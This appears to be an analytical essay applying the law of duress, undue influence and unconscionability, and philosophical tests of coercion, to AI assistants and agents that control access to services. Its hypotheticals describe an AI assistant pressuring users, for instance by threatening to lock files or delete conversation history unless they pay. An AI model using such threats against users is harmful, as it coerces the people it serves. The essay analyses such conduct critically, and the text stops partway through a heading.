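# When an AI's offer becomes coercion: tests from the law of duress, undue influence and unconscionability

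## Consent, contracts and AI systems that control access to services

An AI assistant on a file-storage service might offer its user extra space for ten pounds a month, and a user who ignores the message carries on as before. Or it might say that it will lock the user's files tonight unless they pay ten pounds. Both messages are proposals, meaning conditional statements of the form "if you do X, I will do Y; if not, Z", and a user who pays in response to either has agreed to something. Most people would feel that paying to keep the files unlocked should not count as agreement in the way that buying the extra space does. Economic duress, undue influence and unconscionability are the three main doctrines contract law uses to decide when that feeling is right.

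A user who feels coerced may be mistaken. For example, the user may have stopped paying months ago, so the service has every right to close the account. Whether a proposal is coercive depends largely on the baseline used to judge it, which is either what would normally happen or what the service owes the user.

### What a contract is and why consent matters

A contract is a promise, or a set of promises, that the law will enforce. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021), Susan offers to sell Brody a canoe for a set price. When he accepts, they change their own legal rights and duties. "Offer" here means a statement that becomes binding once the other side accepts it. In discussions of coercion, "offer" has the narrower meaning of a proposal that leaves the recipient no worse off than the baseline if they refuse, while a threat is one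 that leaves them worse off.

With a few narrow exceptions, a person who breaks a contract is liable even if they were not at fault. If a seller promises widgets for $4 that the buyer expects to resell for $10, and then fails to deliver, the seller owes the buyer the $6 of lost profit, even if the buyer has not yet paid anything. The usual justification for holding people to so much is that they chose it. Charles Fried, who argues that contract law enforces the moral duty to keep promises, describes a promise as creating an obligation where none existed before. On most versions of that view, a coerced promise creates no obligation. T. M. Scanlon instead starts from the duty not to harm people by leading them to rely on us, but his principle also covers only a person who "voluntarily and intentionally" leads another to expect something. Both theories therefore require consent to be voluntary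 in some sense, although they disagree about why contracts bind.

Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, argue that a coerced person still chooses, because even someone at gunpoint weighs the options and picks one. They therefore reject the idea that duress destroys free will, though American courts have sometimes written as if it does. They also deny that the feeling of pressure settles whether consent is valid. They borrow a pair of cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which a customer called Uncool wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one case Uncool threatens to stop coming, and in the other he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000 in profit, and the owner feels the same pressure and gives in both times. Dougherty holds, and Kiener and Patterson agree, that the owner's consent is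 valid in the case of the boycott and invalid in the case of the slander. If that is right, the validity of consent depends on what the person applying the pressure did, and not only on the victim's state of mind.

Desperate circumstances alone do not invalidate consent. Kiener and Patterson cite Alan Wertheimer's point that people in dire situations need their consent to count. A cancer patient wants to be able to authorise chemotherapy, and someone close to starvation may want to accept an unattractive job. Treating their agreement as worthless would leave them worse off. Courts reach a similar result by asking who caused the pressure. In *Zuckerman v Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), an American court declined to undo a painting's sale, which its owners had made to secure their safety, because the defendant had not caused their plight. Similarly, a user's need for an AI service, however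 great, does not by itself invalidate their agreement to pay for it.

Coercion is only one way to get someone's agreement. It changes the person's options by attaching a bad consequence to refusal. Deception gives them a false picture of what they are agreeing to or what will happen if they refuse. Persuasion gives them reasons and leaves their options unchanged. These methods can overlap. For example, a message threatening a lock that nobody has scheduled would be both coercive and deceptive. The UK Supreme Court's judgment on economic duress in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021) quotes an earlier opinion that treats advice, persuasion and commercial pressure as ordinary means of obtaining consent, and fraud, undue influence and duress as means the law will not accept.

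### Voidable contracts and rescission

A contract made under duress is "not void, but voidable", according to *Duress Part 4*, an older treatise chapter. It binds both sides until the person who was pressured chooses to set it aside, whereas a void contract never existed in law. The pressured person may instead decide that the deal is worth keeping.

Setting the contract aside is called rescission. Lawyers sometimes use the same word for ending a contract after the other side has broken it, but Tamblyn, in *Separating Rescission and Restitution*, distinguishes the two. Rescission here means cancelling past liabilities as well as future ones. Restitution, the body of rules about giving things back, then governs money or property that has already changed hands, and it applies to both sides. A user who rescinded the agreement to pay for their own files would owe nothing more and could claim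 the ten pounds back. If the payment had also bought a year of extra storage, they might have to give credit for the months they had used.

People can lose the right to rescind a contract, most often by affirming it, which means treating it as binding once the pressure has gone. In the Ontario case *Stott v Merit Investment Corporation* (1988), a manager at an investment firm confronted an employee without warning and made the employee sign a contract to pay off a client's debt. The employee had no chance to consult a lawyer and justifiably feared losing the job. The court would have given a remedy for economic duress, but the employee's later conduct had approved the contract. A user who keeps renewing a subscription long after a threat has passed could lose the right to rescind in the same way.

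On the standard view, rescission can also be blocked by delay, the rights of third parties who have since acquired the property, or an inability to return what one received. Tamblyn objects that a victim who cannot return what they received must keep performing and paying under a contract obtained by duress. He would let the victim cancel the contract and settle the money separately. This would change current law, although equity (the rules developed by the English Court of Chancery to soften the common law) already accepts a money equivalent in some cases. I expect the issue to arise often with digital services, since a customer cannot return a month of computing.

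### The three doctrines

Economic duress lets a party undo a contract that the other side obtained by illegitimate economic pressure, for example by threatening to break an existing contract unless it gets more money. Undue influence requires no threat. It lets a party undo a transaction if someone they trusted, or who otherwise had power over them, took unfair advantage of that position. Under unconscionability, a court can refuse to enforce a bargain that exploits a serious disadvantage, such as poverty, ignorance or lack of advice, or that is grossly unfair.

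In English law, unequal bargaining power is not enough to establish duress, undue influence or unconscionability. As the UK Supreme Court explains, a monopoly supplier may refuse to deal or may insist on terms that the customer finds harsh, and the courts have left it to Parliament to regulate this. So an AI company's prices are not coercive in law merely because the company is much stronger than its users or because they have no other supplier.

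### How duress grew

For most of its history the common law recognised duress only where someone threatened another person's life, limb or liberty. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), a late example, the chairman of an Australian company had threatened to have its managing director killed. The Privy Council held that the director was not bound by the deed he had signed, even though he also had business reasons for signing it.

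The law of duress next came to cover some threats to goods. English courts let people recover money they had paid to get their goods back, but in *Skeate v Beale* (1841) the court would not undo a contract on that ground. Later courts were more willing to do so. In *Hawker Pacific v Helicopter Charter* (1991), a New South Wales court set aside a contract after a firm that had painted a helicopter badly threatened to keep it unless the customer paid more. An assistant that threatens to lock files closely resembles that firm, though files on a company's server may not be "goods" in the legal sense.

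Meanwhile, equity covered some cases that duress did not. In 1937 an English judge, Porter J, considered a guarantee that a finance company had obtained by hinting that it would otherwise prosecute a member of the family for forgery. He understood duress to cover only unlawful force and threats of it, so he relied on undue influence. American courts also borrowed from equity. Williston, in *Sec 1603 Gradual Enlargement Of Duress*, describes a "modern tendency" to release people from any transaction they had no duty to enter and entered out of fear of the other party's wrongful act. He adds that some states moved more slowly than others.

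English judges first accepted economic duress in two shipping cases in the 1970s, and the House of Lords confirmed it in *The Universe Sentinel*, reported in 1983. Kiener and Patterson suggest that the growth of trade and the complexity of commercial deals probably drove the expansion by giving people more ways to pressure each other without physical force.

Common law countries differ on the scope of duress, especially on whether a threat to do something lawful can qualify. The UK Supreme Court accepts that it can, but expects this to be rare in commercial negotiations, partly because English law has no general duty of good faith in contracting. American law recognises a duty of good faith under an existing contract, and the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a threat that breaches this duty as improper. In Australia, appeal courts in Queensland,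 Western Australia and Victoria have approved a test that covers lawful but unconscionable conduct, while the New South Wales Court of Appeal limits duress to unlawful conduct and leaves other forms of pressure to equity. In Canada, Ontario courts require illegitimate pressure, a requirement that New Brunswick courts have criticised as too unclear to use. A threat to close an account that the company is free to close could therefore be duress in Melbourne but not in Sydney, where the user might still get relief in equity.

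### AI systems that can withhold something

An access-controlling AI is a system that can grant, withhold, degrade or price a service that others rely on. Businesses had this power before AI. In the Pakistan International Airlines case, the airline cut a Birmingham travel agent's fortnightly ticket allocation from 300 to 60. The agent sold almost nothing but the airline's tickets, and the contract allowed the cut. An AI system with the right permissions could do something similar to individual customers while talking to them about renewing.

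The most obvious AI system that controls access to services is the account manager, which handles a customer's subscription, billing or support. It can withhold the login, the stored files or the working version of the product, and can slow the service or raise the price.

Business agents buy and sell on behalf of a company or a person. They can withhold supply, orders, credit or a delivery date. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) describes a possible "agentic economy" in which such agents negotiate and carry out transactions for people in ordinary language. Parts of this already exist. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators for supplier deals with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). The same article describes a competition of over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warm agents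 consistently did better than ruthless ones. Opposing agents routinely walked away from one that focused only on winning. This is reassuring only when the other side can walk away, and a supplier that relies on one large customer often can't.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated 186 deals for them, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone for approval. The employees then exchanged the actual goods. In parallel runs, the researchers gave some participants a weaker model, and those participants got worse prices. One broken bike sold for $38 when the weaker model represented the seller and $65 when the stronger one did. Participants still rated the deals as about equally fair whichever model had represented them. I don't think any of this was coercion, since no agent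 had to threaten anybody to get the better price. But it shows that people can do badly out of an AI negotiation without noticing, so user complaints will be a poor guide to where the bad bargains are.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites section 15C of Australia's *Electronic Transactions Act 1999*, under which a contract formed by automated message systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each step. Someone who wants to escape such a contract needs another ground, such as duress, and must also establish who is responsible for what the system did.

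Advisers are AI systems that people consult about money, health, law or work. An adviser can withhold information, a recommendation or a warning, but its greater power probably comes from the user's trust, because someone who has stopped checking the advice may agree to things without any threat. Companions are systems that people talk to for friendship or comfort. A companion app can withhold conversation, the personality the user has got used to and the record of their past conversations. Losing these might be painful even if the user lost no money, and the shipping cases never had to consider that form of dependence. Some products combine several of these roles. For instance, a companion app that charges a monthly fee may use the same character to comfort the user and to ask for the next payment.

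## How a threat differs from an offer

The file-storage assistant's two messages, "pay ten pounds or I will lock your files" and "pay ten pounds or you get no extra storage", have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a robber and a drug company could each say "your money or your life", though the company might be saving somebody. Whether a proposal is a threat therefore depends on the baseline rather than the wording, and philosophers have argued about how to choose that baseline since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion".

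### Nozick's test

On Nozick's definition, roughly, A coerces B if A wants to stop B from doing something and credibly announces that he will make B worse off for doing it, and B holds back at least partly to avoid that. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates the last condition with a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. The robber made a threat, but on this definition he did not coerce the victim.

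To make "worse off" precise, let *b* be how well off the recipient is at the baseline, *r* how well off they are if they refuse, and *a* how well off they are if they accept. Then a proposal is

- a threat if *r* < *b*;
- an offer if *r* = *b* and *a* > *b*.

A passer-by who refuses a robber gets hurt, which doesn't normally happen to people who keep their wallets, so the outcome of refusing (*r*) is worse than the baseline (*b*). Someone who turns down a package holiday is left where they started, so *r* equals *b*.

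The condition on *a* excludes some proposals that people would ordinarily call offers. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, criticises a similar formula by Hillel Steiner with the example of a person who offers a handful of beans for a cow. The cow's owner would be worse off accepting, but a bad offer is still an offer. It therefore seems better to treat *a* > *b* as the mark of an offer worth taking, and to use *r* alone to decide whether a proposal is a threat. This also deals with mixed proposals, which philosophers call "throffers". For example, "I'll give you $10 if you do it and kill you if you don't" is a threat despite the ten dollars.

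Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. An employer might tell workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather keep the factory open and commits to closing it only to frighten the voters, but a warning if the employer would close it anyway and just wants the workers to know. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, marks an intermediate case as disputed, in which the employer would close the factory anyway but announces this to sway the vote.

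### When the two baselines disagree

Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what will probably happen (the expected baseline) or what people ought to do (the moral baseline). The two are the same in the robber's case, because people generally don't shoot pedestrians and ought not to.

The expected and moral baselines give different answers in Nozick's best-known example. An owner beats a slave every morning, for no reason connected with anything the slave does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs an unpleasant task. Suppose that a day without a beating is worth 0 to the slave, a beating −10 and the task −4. On the expected baseline, *b* is −10. Refusing also gives −10 and accepting gives −4, so the proposal is an offer. On the moral baseline, nobody beats the slave, so *b* is at least 0. (It should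 be higher, since nobody should own the slave either.) Refusing leaves the slave at −10, which is below *b*, so the proposal is a threat.

In Nozick's drowning case, a man in a boat tells a drowning swimmer that he will help only in return for a large payment. If boat owners normally rescue swimmers for nothing, the swimmer's expected baseline is being safe on shore, and the demand is a threat. If they normally let swimmers drown, it is an offer. Someone who thinks that people have a duty to carry out easy rescues will call it a threat under either custom, because widespread bad behaviour doesn't lower the moral baseline. Someone who denies that duty will say that the man owes the swimmer nothing, and so is making an offer even by the moral baseline.

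When the expected and moral courses of events differ, Nozick compared the proposal with the one the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the moral course, so the proposal is a threat. Nozick used two drug cases to show that a recipient may instead prefer the expected course. In one, an addict's usual supplier, who normally charges $20, says that today he will hand over the drugs only if the addict beats somebody up. In the other, a stranger makes the same demand after the police have arrested the usual supplier. Even if nobody has a duty to supply the drugs, the addict prefers the expected course, in which the usual supplier sells them for $20, so that supplier's proposal includes a threat. The stranger was not expected to supply anything, so the stranger's proposal is an offer.

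In effect, Nozick's rule sets the baseline *b* at what the recipient could expect or what others owe them, whichever is higher. A proposal is then a threat if refusing it leaves them below *b*.

This makes it very easy for something to count as a threat. The handout gives the example of a shop that has sold bread at 10 lira for a year and then raises the price by more than inflation. Customers preferred the old price and had come to expect it. The new price may be unfair, but it would be odd to call it a threat. Harry Frankfurt made the same objection about merchants in general. He thought that refusing someone a benefit is a threat only if they can't get it elsewhere, need it, and face an unfair price for it. Stevens replies that a threat doesn't require need. If I owe you a million dollars and say that I'll repay it only if you do me a favour, I have threatened you even if you are rich.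 But Stevens concedes that his own test would count a monopolist's price rise as partly a threat, and that Frankfurt seems right to call it just a less generous offer.

Consulting the recipient's preferences only when the baselines differ is also somewhat arbitrary. Michael Gorr proposed consulting them every time. But then a power company that cuts off people who don't pay would be threatening them, because they would prefer free electricity. Gorr accepted some consequences of this kind. If Jones strongly disapproved of Smith's watching television and Smith offered to stop for a fee, Gorr would count the offer as coercive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. That seems like a good reason to reject the proposal.

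### Wertheimer's moral baseline

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies mainly on the moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be. Wertheimer usually takes this to mean that the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in, so a trivial threat isn't coercive even if it is wrongful.

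This fits many ordinary judgements. Kiener contrasts an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "do your job or I will fire you". Both employees might be equally afraid of losing their jobs, but only the first has a right to refuse the demand and keep the job. It also explains Dougherty's nightclub cases, since Uncool is free to stay away from the club but not to spread lies about it.

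The main objection to the moral baseline test is that nobody can apply it without a theory of rights. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, illustrates this with a dispute about capitalism. Nozick argued in a 1974 book that a worker who must either take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided that everyone else has acted within their rights. Socialists reply that the owners have no right to exclude the worker from the means of production. If coercion depends on rights, the two sides must settle who is entitled to what before they can say whether the wage bargain is coercive, and by then, Zimmerman asks, "who would care?" Both sides had thought that coercion would be a reason to condemn the system, but under this test they would have to condemn the system before they could call the bargain coercive.

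A second problem is that some legitimate threats look coercive. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" may be in the right, but most people would still say the officer forced the suspect to drop it. Blackmail is also a problem for a test based on rights, since a blackmailer may be free to carry out the threatened act.

Zimmerman's objection has less force in contract law than in political philosophy. A judge deciding whether a supplier may abandon a signed contract doesn't need a complete theory of justice, because the law already defines what the supplier owes. The judge also needs to know whether an agreement binds, not whether someone lost freedom. Kiener reports that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that their definitions can't directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. To explain that, they too may need to ask whether the pressure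 was legitimate. Wertheimer allowed that different baselines suit different questions. For contracts, the moral baseline seems the better starting point, though it is clear only where people agree about what the parties owe each other.

### Can an offer be coercive?

Zimmerman wanted an account of coercion that didn't depend on prior rights and wrongs. He argued that coercion is objectionable because it undermines freedom, and that a definition should show how. He therefore kept the expected baseline and accepted that the slave owner makes an offer, but he called it a coercive offer. He considered an offer coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer some other feasible starting position and the person making the offer actively prevents them from having it. The owner's offer meets this test because the slave would much rather be free and the owner prevents it.

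Zimmerman explains the second condition with two factory owners on an island. Owner A kidnaps a man from the mainland and leaves him on the beach. The next day A offers him a miserable job, which he must take or starve. Owner B, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches him before A does and offers an equally miserable job. The man would be glad of either job, and both owners exploit him. Only A coerces him, because only A is keeping him from the better jobs on the mainland.

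The same reasoning covers less direct interference. A man who secretly removes the lifejacket from a non-swimmer's boat, and later charges the non-swimmer's life savings for an easy rescue, makes a coercive offer even though he didn't push anyone into the water. Zimmerman is also inclined to say that a trader who corners the market in penicillin coerces the patients who pay the inflated price. If an accident destroyed everyone else's stock, a trader who charged the same price would only be exploiting the patients.

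Zimmerman concludes that wage offers are coercive if workers could feasibly have something much better, such as a workable form of socialism, and capitalists prevent them from having it. He doesn't say whether this is true of any actual economy, and one of his examples shows how hard it would be to tell. When the owner of a steel plant in Youngstown, Ohio, decided to close it, a group of workers and local supporters tried to buy it. A study had found the plan viable, but nobody would lend them the money. Zimmerman leaves open whether the lenders were preventing an alternative or merely declining to help.

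The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement between Zimmerman and those who think only threats coerce may be largely about words. If there is coercion on the island, A coerces the man by kidnapping him and keeping him there, and profits from it through the job offer. This seems right for contract law, because a court that hears about the kidnapping will have ample reason to release the man from his employment contract, whether it blames the kidnapping or the offer.

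Joel Feinberg counted more offers as coercive than Zimmerman did. In his example, a poor woman's child will die without an expensive treatment, and a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for it if she will have sex with him. He didn't cause the illness and isn't blocking any other source of help. If she refuses, the child goes untreated, just as if he had never appeared, so *r* equals *b*. Feinberg still considers the offer coercive, because it arranges her options so that she must comply or suffer something unacceptable.

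A reader can share Feinberg's revulsion and still doubt his explanation. A surgeon who charges an ordinary fee for the same operation also leaves the mother to choose between paying and losing her child, and few people would say that the surgeon coerces her. Feinberg can reply that he also counts the burden of the demand, and that sex with the millionaire is far more burdensome than a fee. But his account still makes coercion depend on what the recipient finds unbearable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an extremely tempting offer could then be coercive, and so could a trivial threat to someone with an unusual phobia, such as a terror of being patted on the back.

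Joan McGregor also sides with Feinberg about the millionaire, but her reason is based on power instead of baselines. She holds that a stronger party coerces a weaker one by exploiting the weaker party's dependence on it and its own ability to influence whether some serious evil happens. The millionaire does this, and a monopoly supplier of something essential might too, which puts McGregor at odds with the English rule that unequal bargaining power is not enough for duress.

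Zimmerman would say that the millionaire exploits the mother without coercing her. That description seems more useful because it separates two complaints that call for different evidence. She would have to point to something he did to her options to show coercion, but she could show exploitation by pointing to what he demanded and how badly she needed help.

### Hale's argument about property

An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's account spotted a weak point in it. Suppose that you steal one of my many cars and use it for years to earn your living. I find it, take it back, and offer to return it if you do an unpleasant job for me. I have removed you from a position that you strongly prefer, just as a thief would if he took a car that you owned. Zimmerman admits that he isn't sure whether my offer is coercive. But if taking back my own car counts as preventing you from having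 it, then locking my shop counts as preventing you from having the goods inside, and any shopkeeper who withholds goods until customers pay might be coercing them.

The economist and lawyer Robert Hale had defended something close to that conclusion in 1923, in an article called *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. Hale observed that a hungry person surrounded by food may not eat it without the owners' permission, and that the state will use force against anyone who tries. To get permission the person needs money, and someone without property can usually get money only by working for someone who has it. So the law of property puts pressure on people to accept the terms that owners set. Workers and customers can also put pressure on owners, by withholding their labour or their money. Hale did not regard this as a reason to abolish property, and he did not use the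 word "coercive" to condemn what it described.

A sale of bread shows how Hale's argument affects Nozick's test. A baker will sell a loaf for £2. On the usual baseline, a customer who refuses has no loaf, as before, so *r* equals *b*. But if the baseline is the position the customer would be in if the law did not protect the baker's bread, the customer could take the loaf for nothing. Then *b* is a free loaf, *r* is below it, and the baker is making a threat. By the same reasoning, the customer is threatening the baker, who could otherwise take the £2. If every sale consists of two threats, the test cannot distinguish threats from offers.

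One reply is that this baseline is less clear than it looks. If one baker lost his property rights for a morning, the customer would get a free loaf, but if nobody could own bread, bakers might stop baking. Nozick noticed a similar problem with punishment. The threat to punish a particular crime is clearly a threat if we compare it with not punishing that crime. But if we compare it with a world without any punishment, it is hard to know how the criminal would fare.

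Hale's argument leaves room for differences of degree. A customer with another bakery next door is under hardly any pressure, while a worker in a town with a single employer may be under a great deal. Courts can also still distinguish threats from offers where the law has already settled who owns what. A court can say that the baker made an offer, because the baker had the right to withhold the bread. For Hale, though, that classification depends on rights that the law created and could change, and is not a natural fact about the bargain. This rarely matters for bread, but it matters more for newer kinds of asset, where calling a proposal an offer may assume that the proposer is entitled to withhold the thing in dispute.

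### A free assistant that starts to charge

An AI assistant has been free for three years, though the company never promised to keep it free. The assistant then tells a user that it now costs 30 a month, and that the company will delete all their past conversations and saved notes if they don't pay.

Suppose that using the assistant is worth 25 a month to this user, and that having the history is worth another 20, whether they keep it there or move it to a different service. Until now they have had 45 a month of value for free. If they pay 30 to keep both, they are left with 15, and if they refuse, they have 0.

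On the expected baseline, *b* is 45 and the message is a threat. On a moral baseline where the company owes its users nothing, *b* is 0. Refusing then leaves the user at 0 and paying leaves them at 15, so the message is an offer. This is a much milder version of the slave case, except that here the expected baseline favours the recipient.

The message combines a fee with a deletion. The company could have charged the fee and let users who left keep a copy of their history. A user who refused to pay would then have 20, more than the 15 they would have after paying, so they would leave. They pay only because the company would otherwise delete their history. The table compares the two versions and adds a third possibility, that the company owes users their history but not a free service.

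| Proposal | If the user pays | If the user refuses | Expected baseline: free service continues (45) | Moral baseline: company owes the history only (20) | Moral baseline: company owes nothing (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee, and leavers keep a copy | 15 | 20 | Threat | Offer, not worth taking | Offer, not worth taking |
| Fee, or deletion | 15 | 0 | Threat | Threat | Offer |

The fee alone is a threat only when judged against the expected baseline. Under Nozick's rule, we would use that baseline because the user prefers it, and so would treat the company like the addict's usual supplier. But the bread objection applies here too, since any business that had ever given something away would be making a threat when it began to charge. It is also unclear what the user should have expected, because this company had charged nothing for 36 months, but free services often introduce fees eventually.

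The assistant's fee alone is more plausibly an offer than a threat. Zimmerman describes a donor who has funded a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. Zimmerman calls this a coercive threat, even though the donor never had to give anything and the demand is just. The case might seem to support the user, but the donor is using money as leverage over a separate decision, whereas the fee is a price for the assistant itself. Three years of free service might create a duty to give reasonable notice, since people will have built habits and work around it, but it is hard to see how it could create a duty to continue for ever.

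The deletion is different, because a company may be free to stop providing a service but not to destroy what its users have stored there. The user wrote much of the history, and whether they have a claim to it doesn't depend on whether anyone promised them free service. If the company owes the user a copy, *b* is 20, *r* is 0, and the deletion is a threat. Zimmerman's account could reach a similar verdict without mentioning rights, if the company could feasibly let users download their history but blocks them from doing so. The user would strongly prefer to have a copy before deciding about the fee, and the company prevents that. If the user has already downloaded everything, refusing to pay leaves them at 20 and the deletion takes nothing from them.

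The company might say that it was only giving a warning. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents respond to threats, describes a threatened act as one that harms the target and that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in doing. That suggests looking at what the company does when it has nothing to gain from a threat. If it deletes every inactive account after 90 days, to save storage or protect privacy, the message may be a fair warning, though the user could still complain that they had no way to make a copy. If it keeps other inactive histories for years and schedules deletion only for people who decline to pay, the deletion looks like a way to pressure them into paying.

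Not everyone who pays after such a message does so to avoid the deletion. A second user might value the assistant at 50 a month and the history at 20. If the company charged the fee without threatening deletion, this user would end up with 40 by paying and 20 by quitting, so they would have paid anyway. The company has made the same threat to both users, but on Nozick's definition it has coerced the second only if avoiding the deletion was part of their reason for paying.

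## When pressure is illegitimate

If a company owes its users a copy of their stored history, telling them to pay or lose it is a threat. A user who paid might still be unable to get the money back. In English law, economic duress requires pressure that is illegitimate, that caused the agreement, and that left the victim with no reasonable alternative. Judges mostly agree on these requirements but have struggled with the word "illegitimate". They find it easiest to apply when somebody threatens to do something unlawful, such as breaking a contract, and much harder when the threatened act is lawful, such as closing an account or declining to renew a licence.

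### Threats to break a contract or withhold a debt

The standard English example is *Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989). Kafco, a small importer of basketware, hired Atlas to deliver an order to the retail chain Woolworths for £1.10 a carton. Atlas's manager had guessed that each load would hold at least 400 cartons, but the first held about 200, so the price was too low for Atlas. Atlas then sent a driver with a new agreement that set a minimum charge of £440 a load, and told him to leave without the goods unless Kafco signed. Christmas was close, Kafco couldn't find another carrier, and losing the Woolworths order would have ruined it, so it signed. When Atlas later sued for the higher charge, the court refused to enforce it.

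Atlas had promised to deliver at the lower price, so its refusal would have left Kafco worse off than under any plausible baseline. A storage company would be doing much the same thing if it sold a year's access at a fixed price and then had its assistant demand more in the sixth month.

Even a threat to breach a contract may not be enough to make pressure illegitimate. According to Gray's *Lawful Act Duress in Australia*, the English judge in *DSND Subsea v Petroleum Geo-Services* (2000) treated a threatened breach as one factor among several, including whether the party applying the pressure acted in good faith and whether the victim protested at the time. This leaves some room for a supplier that honestly believes the contract lets it stop work.

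In *Totem Marine v Alyeska* (1978), the pressure came from an unpaid bill. Totem had carried materials for Alyeska, the company building the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and claimed it was owed between $260,000 and $300,000. It was close to bankruptcy and settled for $97,500. Totem alleged that Alyeska had withheld payment knowing Totem was desperate. The Alaska Supreme Court decided only that these allegations, if true, could amount to duress, and sent the case back for trial. Kiener and Patterson describe the court as having found duress, which overstates the ruling.

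American lawyers can also consult a list. Section 176 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* treats some threats as improper whatever the terms of the resulting deal:

- a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass or defamation), or a threat that would itself be a crime or a tort if it obtained property;
- a threat of criminal prosecution;
- a threat to sue, if the person makes it in bad faith;
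- a threat that breaches the duty of good faith and fair dealing under a contract with the recipient.

It treats others as improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair:

- a threat to do something that would harm the recipient without significantly benefiting the threatener;
- a threat that works much better because the threatener has already dealt unfairly with the recipient;
- any other use of power for illegitimate ends.

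Alyeska's alleged conduct closely fits the entry on earlier unfair dealing, since withholding the money made Totem so easy to pressure. The entry on harm without benefit could matter for digital services, where a company may gain almost nothing from deleting a departing customer's files except the power to threaten it. The final entry gives a court little guidance because it explains improper threats in terms of illegitimate ends.

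### When the threatened act is lawful

The Restatement's list includes some lawful acts, such as reporting a crime. English judges reached a similar position through *The Universe Sentinel*, in which the House of Lords confirmed economic duress. The International Transport Workers' Federation was campaigning against owners who registered their ships in countries with weak labour rules. It arranged for workers to refuse to service one ship until the owner met its demands, including a payment of $6,480 to the union's welfare fund. The House of Lords let the owner recover that payment.

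The union's action was a tort unless a statute on trade disputes protected it, so the judges didn't have to decide whether a lawful threat could be duress. But they called the pressure "illegitimate" rather than "unlawful". Lord Scarman, who dissented on the result, said that a threat of lawful action could also be duress, depending on what the person making it demanded.

The Court of Appeal considered a lawful threat in *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994). CTN ordered cigarettes from Gallaher, which delivered them to the wrong warehouse. Thieves took the whole consignment before Gallaher could move it. Gallaher believed, wrongly, that CTN bore the risk of theft, and demanded the £17,000 price. When CTN refused, Gallaher said it would stop giving CTN credit on future orders. CTN paid and then sued to get its money back.

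CTN lost. Steyn LJ, who gave the main judgment, noted that CTN and Gallaher were trading companies dealing at arm's length, and that Gallaher was free to withdraw credit for any reason or none. He thought it "critically important" that Gallaher honestly believed CTN owed the money. He accepted that a lawful threat between businesses could be duress, but expected this to be rare. One of the other judges was uneasy about the outcome because Gallaher knew by the time of the appeal that CTN had never owed the £17,000, yet Gallaher still hadn't returned it.

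A New Zealand case shows why courts hesitate to go further. In *Dold v Murphy* (2020), the three owners of a tourism company received an unexpectedly high offer of 112 million Australian dollars for it. Murphy, who held 6.2% of the shares, refused to sell unless each of the others paid him an extra 2 million. They agreed, and one of them later claimed duress. The court thought Murphy had been opportunistic but upheld the deal because he had no duty to sell. If his demand had counted as duress, it would be hard to see how anyone could safely hold out for a better price.

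### The airline and the travel agent

The leading English decision on lawful threats is *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in August 2021. Times Travel was a Birmingham travel agent whose two directors were father and son. The airline, which was the only one flying directly between Britain and Pakistan, cut the agency's ticket allocation from 300 to 60. It could also end their contract on about a month's notice. The airline's barrister accepted that the contract was one-sided and that the agency had built its business on the airline without legal protection.

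By 2012, many agents were complaining that the airline owed them commission, and some had sued. On 14 September the airline told all its British agents that their contracts would end on 31 October, and offered new ones. Three days later it cut Times Travel's ticket allocation. The trial judge found that the agency could not have survived much longer on the smaller allocation. Earlier in September, one of the directors had asked to take home a draft of the new contract so that he could read it properly, discuss it with his son and get legal advice, but the airline refused. Times Travel signed the new contract on 24 September.

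The new contract restored the tickets, but in it Times Travel waived every claim for commission under its earlier contracts. The largest claim, for a basic commission of 9% on ticket sales, came to about £1.2 million before deductions. The agency also claimed roughly £250,000 to £300,000 in additional commission, and about £57,000 because the airline had left fuel surcharges out of its calculations.

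Times Travel sued in 2014. The trial judge, Mr Justice Warren, held that the airline had owed the basic commission, but accepted that it genuinely believed it had stopped owing this in 2010. He rejected the claim for additional commission. He thought the claim about fuel surcharges was so strong that the agency could have won it without a trial, but neither side had proved whether the airline acted in good faith on that smaller claim. He allowed the agency to rescind the new contract for duress.

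The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in 2019. It held that lawful pressure is not duress if the person applying it honestly believes they are entitled to what they want, even if the belief is unreasonable. All five Supreme Court justices agreed that Times Travel should lose, but gave two different explanations. The agency therefore could not recover commission that the trial judge had found the airline owed.

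Times Travel accepted that it had signed because it feared losing its tickets, which the airline was free to withhold, so the unpaid commission did not make this a simple case of unlawful pressure. In Totem's case, the pressure came from the unpaid money itself.

### Reprehensible conduct or a bad-faith demand

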